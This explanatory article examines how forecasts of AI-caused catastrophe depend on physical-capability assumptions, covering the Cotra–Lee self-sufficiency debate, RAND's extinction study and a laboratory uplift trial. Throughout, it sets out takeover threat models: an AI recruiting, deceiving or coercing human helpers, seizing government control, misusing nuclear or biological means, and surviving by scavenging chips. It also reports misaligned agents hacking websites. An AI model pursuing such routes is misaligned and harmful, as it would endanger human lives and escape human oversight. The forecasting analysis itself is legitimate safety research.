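# Physical-capability assumptions in forecasts of when advanced AI could cause physical harm

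## What these forecasts estimate and why physical means matter

Forecasts of physical harm from advanced AI estimate when an AI could first kill great numbers of people, leave human institutions unable to control events, or cause human extinction. The event whose date a forecaster estimates is the endpoint. Most public argument about these dates is about the AI itself and when it will reason, plan and invent as well as people do. But an AI can act on the world only through something else, such as a power grid, a hired courier or a robot arm. Every forecaster therefore has to make physical-capability assumptions, which are premises about what physical means the AI will use and how soon it could use them. Forecasters often leave these assumptions unstated, and they can move the estimated date by decades.

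### Misalignment, capable AI and superintelligence

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen by accident, because developers train these systems on examples and feedback and cannot fully predict what a system will learn. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misalignment does not require malice or consciousness. Misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

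Capable AI here means AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled humans in every field. Other writers use different names and set the bar at different heights. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" for a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, working alone for days or weeks, in millions of copies, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the more common term AGI, artificial general intelligence, for something more modest: AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Two people who agree about AI progress can therefore give dates several years apart. Alexander, for example, gives even odds that less than four years will separate his AGI from AI that is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of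 fields.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Alexander defines a second, stronger grade, named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year if it independently controlled labs and factories. A forecaster who treats Alexander's date for this AI as the date when such progress begins assumes that the AI has already been given that control.

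### The date of harm as a sum

A single identity organises the whole subject:

date of harm capacity = date of capable AI + physical delay

The physical delay is the time between the arrival of capable AI and the moment it has the physical means that the endpoint requires. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing, but forecasters who use it have to state the delay explicitly. The delay can be close to zero if everything the AI needs already exists and is within its reach. It can be negative if a narrower system in charge of something dangerous could do the harm before AI matches people in every field. It can also shrink before capable AI arrives, because companies are already building robots and factories.

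Several prominent forecasts of the first number have moved very close to the present. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. That milestone covers only AI research, so it should come somewhat before capable AI in the full sense. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Alexander's forecast is later and much less certain, with a 25% chance of AGI as he defines it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

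The second number gets far less attention. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, and one chain appears 14 times among 12 speakers. In this chain, AI becomes vastly more capable and has goals at odds with human welfare; it seeks resources and its own preservation; most possible goals have no place for humans; so it overrides or displaces humanity, causing extinction or catastrophe. No step specifies physical means such as weapons, factories or labor. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI makes a similar complaint about the more technical debate, writing that people have thought hard about how good the AIs might be and hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build.

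The lack of a body is a weak answer to concerns about AI causing physical harm, though sceptics sometimes treat it as a full one. Amodei's powerful AI has no body, but it can order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions, and operate any tool, robot or laboratory instrument that a computer controls. He adds that people already do plenty on behalf of others they have never met. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the danger does not require superintelligence, because a huge and fast-growing population of merely human-level AIs, acting only through the internet, could come to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources.

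These arguments show that a disembodied AI could have large effects, but not which effects or how soon. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system's effective power depends as much on its circumstances as on its intelligence: how autonomously it runs, what resources it can reach, what authority people have delegated to it, how well it coordinates with others, and what controls surround it. The same model can therefore be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another. They also argue that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction, because each further step from disruption to extinction needs its own evidence.

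### Five kinds of physical means

The things an AI might use to act on the world fall into five groups:

- Existing weapons and infrastructure are what governments and companies have already built, from arsenals and power grids to self-driving cars, and an AI would need only access to them.
- Human helpers are people whom an AI pays, persuades, deceives or coerces into doing physical work.
- Robots, above all general-purpose ones, could take over the tasks for which an AI would otherwise depend on human hands.
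- Automated industry is a network of mines, power plants and factories that builds more machines without human labour, so that output could grow faster and faster in what some writers call an industrial explosion.
- Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, would build products by mechanically positioning molecules with nanoscale machines.

The first two groups already exist in enormous quantities. The delay for them is the time an AI would need to gain access or recruit people, which might be short. Robots exist, but in small numbers and with limited skills. A self-expanding automated industry does not exist, though its components do. For both robots and automated industry, the key quantity is the doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots or total industrial output takes to double. Over ten years, a stock grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every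 year but only fourfold if it doubles every five years. Molecular manufacturing in the full sense has never existed.

An AI does not need all five means. Its delay is the time until the first sufficient route opens, and one means can help it obtain another, as when hired people assemble the first robots. A forecaster who shows that one route is slow has therefore shown little about the overall delay. A sceptic about humanoid robots still has to explain why human helpers would not be enough, and a sceptic about nanotechnology has to explain why robots would not be.

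### Two forecasters who agree about AI

Two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both expect capable AI in January 2030. Ruth thinks it could do catastrophic harm using existing weapons and infrastructure, along with people it could hire or fool. She allows three weeks for preparation, so her date for catastrophic harm is February 2030. Omar thinks armies, engineers and ordinary users would soon cut off the AI's access to all of these, and that it would first need a vast workforce of robots and the industry to maintain them. He allows thirty years for that, so his date is 2060.

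Learning more about AI progress alone would not bring Ruth's and Omar's forecasts closer. If new results persuaded both of them that capable AI will arrive in 2028, Ruth's forecast would move to 2028 and Omar's to 2058, still thirty years apart. To narrow the gap, they would have to argue about access controls, robot hands, factory construction and people's willingness to take orders from a machine. They might also find that Ruth was forecasting mass casualties and Omar human extinction, in which case they would differ by some of those thirty years only because they were forecasting different events.

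Real forecasters differ in much the same way. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, debate when AI systems could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this more likely than not within ten years. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee has a median of fifty years and gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Yet, as Cotra recalls in the debate, Lee had said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years. He doubts that it would have enough bodies. (Cotra has argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that disagreement about AI risk in general is mostly about the pace of physical technology.)

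One person's estimates can show the same spread. Alexander also estimates the gap between AGI and a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. In Astral Codex Ten he gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under fifty. He is much more uncertain about this gap than about when AGI will arrive. The middle half of his distribution spans 47 years for the gap and 18 years for AGI, from 2027 to 2045. He calls his figures "hand-wavey", and the gap is not purely physical, because an AI could also cross the line by persuading people or by gaining control of enough of the government and economy.

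Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports one of the shortest forecasts, in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. A takeover that soon would leave almost no room for physical delay, so it would have to rely on means that exist now or that factories could produce within months.

### Possible, invented, built in quantity

People arguing about the delay often conflate three questions: whether a technology is physically possible, how fast AI could develop a working version, and how fast anyone could then build it in quantity. Proof that a technology is possible is little evidence of how fast it could be developed or built in quantity.

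In spaceflight, a correct calculation of what physics permits came decades before the machine. Epoch AI recounts that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid fuels, but not gunpowder, could drive a rocket fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity. The first rocket reached outer space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying signals around the world by satellite about 19 years before it was done. Epoch AI picked these cases because the predictions came true, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such reasoning fails. The decades between calculation and machine passed at the speed of human research, and the second question is how much capable AI would shorten them. AI could do the thinking faster, but more thinking may not help much with building things and waiting for tests to finish.

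Lee's reporting on sidewalk robots bears on the third question. He visited a company whose robots already delivered lunches reliably, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Lee thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough, and blames repair costs, thin margins and the human labour the robots still needed. For humanoid robots, he expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the necessary human abilities and 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable machines. He bases this on commercial products in peacetime, and an AI or a government in a hurry might accept costs that no delivery company would. But a forecaster who dates the harm from the first good prototype leaves out the time needed to get from that prototype to mass deployment.

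The main unresolved question differs for each of the five means. For existing weapons and infrastructure, all three questions were settled long ago, and only access remains uncertain. For robots, invention is partly done, and the main uncertainty is quantity. For molecular manufacturing, experts still dispute the first question, at least for the more ambitious designs.

### Capacity and the chance that an AI would try

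The identity gives a date for the *capacity* to do harm. Whether an AI would use that capacity is a separate question that requires different evidence. Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and he calls the "if it chose to" the key question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Propensity concerns whether an AI would use its capacity, while the other two conditions are part of the capacity itself. Environment is included because a system connected to a power grid has a physical means that an isolated one lacks.

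Laboratory research on misbehaviour mostly informs that other side. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and persuasion. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Persuasion is relevant to estimating how an AI might recruit human helpers, but forecasters can learn little about robots or factories from the other properties.

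A forecaster gets from capacity to a probability of harm by multiplying probabilities. If there is a 50% chance that some AI has the capacity by 2040, and a 20% chance that it would then want to use it and act, the chance of an attempt backed by real capacity is 10%. Alexander also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity, given the safety work that companies now do. He would raise it to 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage. That increase would multiply the risk by two and a half without changing the date of capacity.

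The two quantities affect each other. A long physical delay gives researchers, and AI systems working for them, more time to find and correct misalignment before it causes the most serious harm. An AI might also act years before it has the capacity to succeed. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens the public as much as the September 11 attacks did. The alarm from an early attempt might lead governments to close off some of the physical means, which would lengthen the delay.

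A forecaster who wants a date has to define the endpoint first, because killing many people, taking control and surviving without humans require different equipment. It then makes sense to start with what already exists and move towards what nobody has built: weapons, infrastructure and human helpers, then robots, automated industry and finally molecular manufacturing. Once the forecaster has an estimate for each, they can combine the estimates into a delay, add it to the date of capable AI, and see how much the result changes when one assumption does. Expert surveys and published takeover scenarios are best used last, as checks, because they also rest on physical assumptions.

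## Choosing the endpoint: mass harm, loss of control, or AI that needs no humans

An AI would need different equipment to kill a great many people, to take lasting control of human affairs, or to outlive humanity. A forecaster can therefore give very different dates for these three outcomes, which listeners treat as one catastrophe. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that misaligned AIs will probably be in charge in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but that he does not think everyone will probably be dead by then.

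### Three endpoints and what each requires

Of the three endpoints, mass casualties require the least equipment. The forecaster sets a threshold, such as a million deaths, and the AI needs some way to reach it. Existing weapons or infrastructure might be enough. The AI does not have to win a conflict or keep anything running afterwards, and the endpoint is still met if engineers shut down every copy of the AI a week later.

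Lasting loss of human control is harder to cause, because the AI has to keep defeating people who want to remove it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge on Earth as humans are today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Such an AI needs computers that people cannot switch off, electricity to run them, and enough force or authority to survive repeated challenges. People could still be doing nearly all the physical work. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would count it as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. Overthrowing a single government is a smaller event, because the AI might hold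 power for only a month and other armed states could still respond.

Human extinction with the AI surviving is the hardest of the three endpoints to reach. The AI would have to kill everyone, including people in remote places, and then keep operating without the work people had been doing for it.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, named and defined that last condition. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure that supports them: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. If every human suddenly died, these AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, by which Cotra means until they reach hard physical limits, on Earth or in space.

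Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out. Cotra pictures swarms of robots maintaining the power supply and data centers, if the hardware is like today's. To multiply, the AIs could at first make their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would need more chips. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centers for the finished chips and power plants to run them. To keep growing, the AIs would then have to find new energy and raw materials as the old sources ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to take science well beyond what humans know.

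Her milestone requires growth as well as survival, so an AI that could outlive humanity and keep itself running for a century without expanding would not meet it.

The milestone also depends on what people have built and handed over to AI. AI might be able to run every part of its own supply chain while humans still construct and maintain the power plants. If those humans all died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy robots fast enough to save the grid, though Cotra acknowledges that it might find a creative solution. She thinks there will probably be a period when many robots are working, humans still do odd jobs throughout the system, and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining humans are.

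She ties self-sufficiency to extinction because AIs that killed everyone before they could operate without humans would also destroy themselves. This reasoning holds for an AI that wants to survive and judges its own readiness correctly. An AI that didn't care about surviving, or that overestimated its robots, could cause extinction without being self-sufficient.

Cotra gives better-than-even odds that a self-sufficient AI population will exist within ten years, and thinks one might exist within five. To illustrate the ten-year forecast, she imagines a plague killing every human in the first quarter of 2036, and says the AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries. Her dates assume that AI will be put to use soon after it is capable enough. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years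 after that point, because the companies are already automating as fast as they can. She calls this an open research problem.

### Why Cotra and Lee are decades apart

Timothy B. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never arrives. In his debate with Cotra, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, much of the gap between their forecasts comes from their different explanations of why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their "brains", as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing bodies useful almost at once, and the remaining question would be how many bodies factories could make. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that current supplies of one precision part limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year.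 Lee thinks the bodies themselves fall well short of human ones, above all in their hands and in how long they last between repairs.

Cotra asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, he would extrapolate the trend as people do for solar panels. Lee agreed that costs fall fairly predictably once mass production starts, but said that reliability doesn't improve as predictably, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. He compared this to the experience of Waymo, the self-driving car company, whose software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago. Reaching 99.99% meant cutting failures a hundredfold, and nobody could tell in advance how long that would take.

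Lee's point about repairs is strongest for machines that have to earn a profit. An AI fighting for its existence could use robots that no business would buy, provided it had the parts and did not need too many robots. Lee himself says that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week, but he thinks it would need vastly more. He also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A breakthrough in robot hands may therefore matter less than the number of robots or how long they last.

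His other main argument concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people have but have not written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover much of it by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

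In Lee's thought experiment, the experts vanish overnight. This fits an AI that kills people early and then has to run plants it has never run, but it fits poorly if the AI has first spent years working in those plants beside the experts and recording what they do. Each year of ordinary commercial automation makes losing the experts less of an obstacle for an AI that waits, so forecasters need to specify which kind of AI they mean.

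Lee doubted that automating chip plants would be as profitable as Cotra assumed. It would save the salaries of some thousands of workers, but he questioned whether the plants would run much faster without them. Cotra answered that the profit lies in building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that the United States lacks trained people to staff new plants. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that the bottleneck was moving the Taiwanese experts' unwritten knowledge to America, in which case robots doing routine tasks would not help much.

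Companies further up the supply chain have less profit motive to automate. Collier pointed out that chip production depends on many such companies, in mining, logistics and the manufacture of thousands of components. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over all this work at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of each job and a person to do the rest, because that combination is cheaper. Industry could then become enormously productive and still depend on people almost everywhere. Cotra's analogy is only modest evidence about robots that have to work in mines, because it comes from software, where training material was plentiful and failed attempts did little damage.

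Self-sufficiency might also come without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The slowness of robot factories alone does not rule out this route. Lee does not rule it out either, but he notes that although aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, engineers are nowhere near building an artificial bird that can land on a branch. He says a machine that heals like a human finger might likewise need technology that takes decades to develop. The two disagree about how quickly superintelligent systems could make such discoveries.

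Lee and Cotra largely agree on what evidence to watch over the next two or three years. Both would track the number and quality of humanoid robots that factories make, and Lee puts particular weight on cost and ease of repair. Lee would take a rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre humanoids, as a sign that he is wrong. If robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he would conclude that people still do something essential. Cotra also wants someone to list what humans and machines do at every step of the production chain for AI, and to see whether the human share shrinks.

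Cotra has become more alarmed about the speed of AI progress since her January essay. In November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. This mainly affects forecasts of when capable AI will arrive. It should change Lee's forecast much less, because he expects robotics, rather than AI's intelligence, to cause most of the delay. It would matter more to him if he came to believe that superintelligence could invent a way to do without robots.

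### How many people an AI still needs

An AI population is self-sufficient when it needs no people to sustain it, but the number of people it needs is informative long before it reaches zero. In the debate, Cotra's rough guess was that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra thinks the threat changes once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could then sustain the AI.

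Suppose, for illustration, that the figure is 30 million now and the worrying level is 3,000. That is a ten-thousandfold reduction, or a little over thirteen halvings. At one halving a year, the number would reach 3,000 in about thirteen years, and at one every six months, in under seven. But it may not fall so steadily. Lee doubts that it could drop to thousands while modern industry keeps running, because even if robots do 99% of each job, the people who do the rest will have to be scattered across the world. If the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables.

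The kind of people an AI depends on matters as well as the number. An AI that depends on experienced chip engineers is vulnerable because a few thousand specialists could refuse to work. If it knew everything those engineers know, it would need people only for manual work, and could direct almost anyone through a camera and an earpiece. Lee thinks an AI could in principle run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he estimates that it would need tens of millions of workers and hopes that people would not accept it.

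AI could gain control over human workers well before it could do without them. Governments rule economies of many millions of people without being able to do those people's jobs, and an AI that controlled a government's money, communications and police would be in a similar position. Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take over and hold power securely while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. They might also reach self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario from Christiano that would require no new robots, in which billions of AI copies take control of internet-based infrastructure and then overthrow the US government.

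Dependence on human workers would still constrain such an AI. It would have to keep them alive, fed and supplied with power, and they could strike or sabotage equipment. It would therefore have a strong reason to build robots and reduce the number of people it needed. Cotra suggests watching for efforts to become more self-sufficient, which could serve as a warning sign because even an AI that attempted a takeover very soon would make such efforts.

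### Could a few chips and a robot rebuild?

This section has so far assumed that an AI needs something like today's industry to survive. Two participants in an online discussion of AI takeover debated whether an AI could rebuild industry from almost nothing. The critic of this idea argued that chips and robots depend on long supply chains, which any disruption severe enough to disempower humanity would break. The critic predicted that an AI that had not already automated the economy would break down within weeks or months, and that its recovery would take at least 300 to 3,000 years.

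The other participant replied with a thought experiment. All humans die at once, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and operating two robots by remote control. The robots can build more robots from scrap, and each time they salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. Solar cells last about thirty years, and chips reportedly last for decades. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and data centres contain far more. Crude robots that students built for $20,000 can already cook and vacuum under remote control, and one robot can repair another. The AI would need a long time to rebuild a chip industry, but it would be under no time pressure. Because it would not have to compete on cost, it could also use simpler methods than humans do, such as filling huge buildings with slow chip-making machines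 that are far easier to build.

The critic objected that the power grid would fail within days and that the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. But the story gave the AI a solar panel so that it would not need a grid. Once the critic saw this, they accepted that such an AI could rebuild, painfully and slowly.

Their agreement depends on how much computing power a capable AI needs. The thought experiment assumed one chip per human-level mind, but the critic expected the first powerful systems to need much more. An AI that runs only on thousands of linked chips in a data centre would need a lot of steady power and cooling, so the original objection would apply to it almost fully. The thought experiment also assumes that a good enough mind can get skilled work out of clumsy machines, which is Cotra's position in the argument about brains and bodies.

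If both assumptions hold, an AI could outlive humanity with far less than an automated economy, and forecasters who assume it would need robot-run mines and chip plants would predict extinction too late. The date for loss of control would not change. Two robots scavenging for parts could not defend themselves against even a small group of human survivors, so the AI could rebuild only if everyone was already dead or unable to find it.

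### Using one endpoint's date as evidence about another

People who compare forecasts often treat a date for one endpoint as an argument about another. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked about the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity within 6 to 12 months, and Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. These estimates are similar in size but describe different events over different periods.

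| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in Patel | AI takeover | Closer to 10% than 1% within a year |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | Misaligned AIs in control | Probable within a couple of years without a substantial slowdown |
| Hubinger, in CBS News | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within ten years |
| Cotra, in Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Over 50% within ten years |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within twenty years |

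Lee and Christiano could both be right, because their forecasts are for different endpoints. Lee's figure of fifty years is for AI that needs no humans, while Christiano's AIs could take over a world in which humans still run the power plants. Citing Lee therefore doesn't rebut Christiano, and Christiano's forecast isn't a sign that extinction is a year away.

A single forecast can also cover two endpoints. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a reasonable chance that in six months there is a disaster that kills very large numbers of people, "or where the government is overthrown." Because that chance covers either event, readers can't tell from it how likely he thinks mass death is. The magazine adds that such near dates are outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover. Zvi complains more generally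 that people who quote timelines are talking about different things.

The dates for different endpoints are nevertheless connected. For an AI that means to survive and judges its situation correctly:

date of extinction capacity = the later of (date it could kill everyone) and (date it is self-sufficient)

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to kill everyone by 2030 and to be self-sufficient by 2036. If extinction capacity requires both, the AI has it in 2036. New evidence that AI could kill everyone by 2028 would not change that date, though it might well bring forward the date for mass casualties. Evidence that the robots needed for self-sufficiency will take until 2045 would delay extinction capacity by nine years, but it would not reduce the risk of an AI killing millions in 2030.

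Because of this connection, Lee and Hubinger disagree even though they are forecasting different events. If extinction requires self-sufficient AI, and the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years is below 10%, then the chance of extinction within ten years must also be below 10%. Someone who accepts both numbers has to believe that an AI might kill everyone without being able to outlast them, either because it didn't care about surviving or because it wrongly thought it would survive.

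## Estimating harm by means that already exist

An AI that builds nothing new has the shortest physical delay, because it needs time only to gain access, find helpers and get the physical work done properly. In the invented example of Ruth and Omar, Ruth allowed three weeks for all of this. Whether a figure like hers is reasonable depends on the endpoint and on how much of the work people have to do.

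### RAND's test of extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that people are too numerous, adaptable and scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they excluded any catastrophe that left a viable group of survivors.

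A RAND team examined three ways an AI might cause human extinction, including nuclear weapons and pathogens. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave people who could rebuild. Pathogens were harder to dismiss, although a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach every one of them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but could not rule them out.

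The third case was malicious geoengineering, or deliberately overheating the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The team did find "a true extinction threat" here, though it was unclear to them what part AI would play. Vermeer concludes overall that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident. That is a fair summary, but it can hide how close the geoengineering case came to refuting the team's initial hypothesis.

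According to the report, an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep working without human maintainers.

To kill everyone, an AI would have to keep working without human maintainers, a requirement that resembles Cotra's self-sufficiency. It applies even to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, because the AI would still have to kill the last survivors after society and its power supply had collapsed. The bar is lower than Cotra's, though, because the AI would have to run only until it had found the survivors, perhaps on stored fuel and spare parts, and might never need to make a new chip.

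An AI-initiated nuclear war failed RAND's test, but Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic, so it would easily pass a threshold of a million deaths in a forecast of mass casualties. The report considers three ways AI might lead to nuclear use: a government could build it into launch decisions, it could mislead the officials who hold launch authority, or it could gain control without authorisation. None of these requires a new machine, and their likelihood depends on safeguards and on what governments choose to automate.

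### An AI already in control could take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, replied a month later that RAND had overlooked the main danger. It argued that people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, because they only need to break resistance. It gave the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI that had gained control in a similar way, the Observatory said, could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also saw no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to the three methods RAND had picked.

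The point about time is correct. An AI in secure control would not have to hide or hurry, and it could make people build robots for it before it harmed them, so it would avoid most of the obstacles RAND found. RAND's assessment of "immensely hard" applies to an AI acting against a world that still works and can fight back.

But the reply assumes that an AI could take control, and Rotterdam does not show that this would be easy. When the city was bombed, the German army had already invaded the Netherlands and was ready to occupy it. German bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941, and Britain kept fighting. An AI would need some equivalent of an occupying army, and neither RAND nor the Observatory worked out how it would get one.

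Forecasters can use both arguments if they estimate the direct route to extinction separately from the route through control. Suppose the chance of an AI directly causing extinction by 2040 is 0.1%, the chance that it takes lasting control by then is 10%, and the chance that an AI in control would eventually wipe people out is 30%. The route through control then contributes 3%, thirty times as much as the direct route. This figure belongs in an estimate of total risk, but it is little help in predicting the date of extinction, because the deaths might come in 2045 or in 2245.

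### What human helpers can and cannot supply

Until robots can do the work, an AI that wants something moved, mixed or installed has to find people to do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare, because most people don't want to commit one and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources. A misaligned AI would have its own goal and expertise, so it would not need to find one person with both, and its helpers could do their part without knowing its purpose.

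Motivated helpers have not been enough to kill a million people in the past. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several people who work on biological risk told The Irish Times that AI might make it easier for groups like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to cause harm. The cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on Tokyo commuter trains killed 13 people and injured thousands. Its members were willing to kill and had obtained a chemical weapon, but the death toll was far below a threshold of a million.

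Helpers who do not know a project's purpose may still notice something odd and report it. If each helper has an independent 2% chance of doing so, a project that needs five helpers has about a 90% chance of going unreported, and one that needs fifty has about a 36% chance. A forecaster should therefore be much more sceptical of routes that need many helpers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has yet independently started a biological-weapons project, bought materials for one or run unsupervised experiments towards one.

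### A trial in a real laboratory

Someone also has to do the physical work correctly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice helps beginners do this. They randomly split 153 people from around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

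The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The target virus was a type that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

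The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

The trial does not show that AI was useless. Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the comparison. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with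 a slightly harmful effect or a doubling, but hardly with a tenfold gain. People with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

Whether this result will hold for later models depends on why the beginners failed. If they lacked tacit knowledge that text cannot convey, smarter models will help only a little, but if the models misled them, the result will go out of date as models improve.

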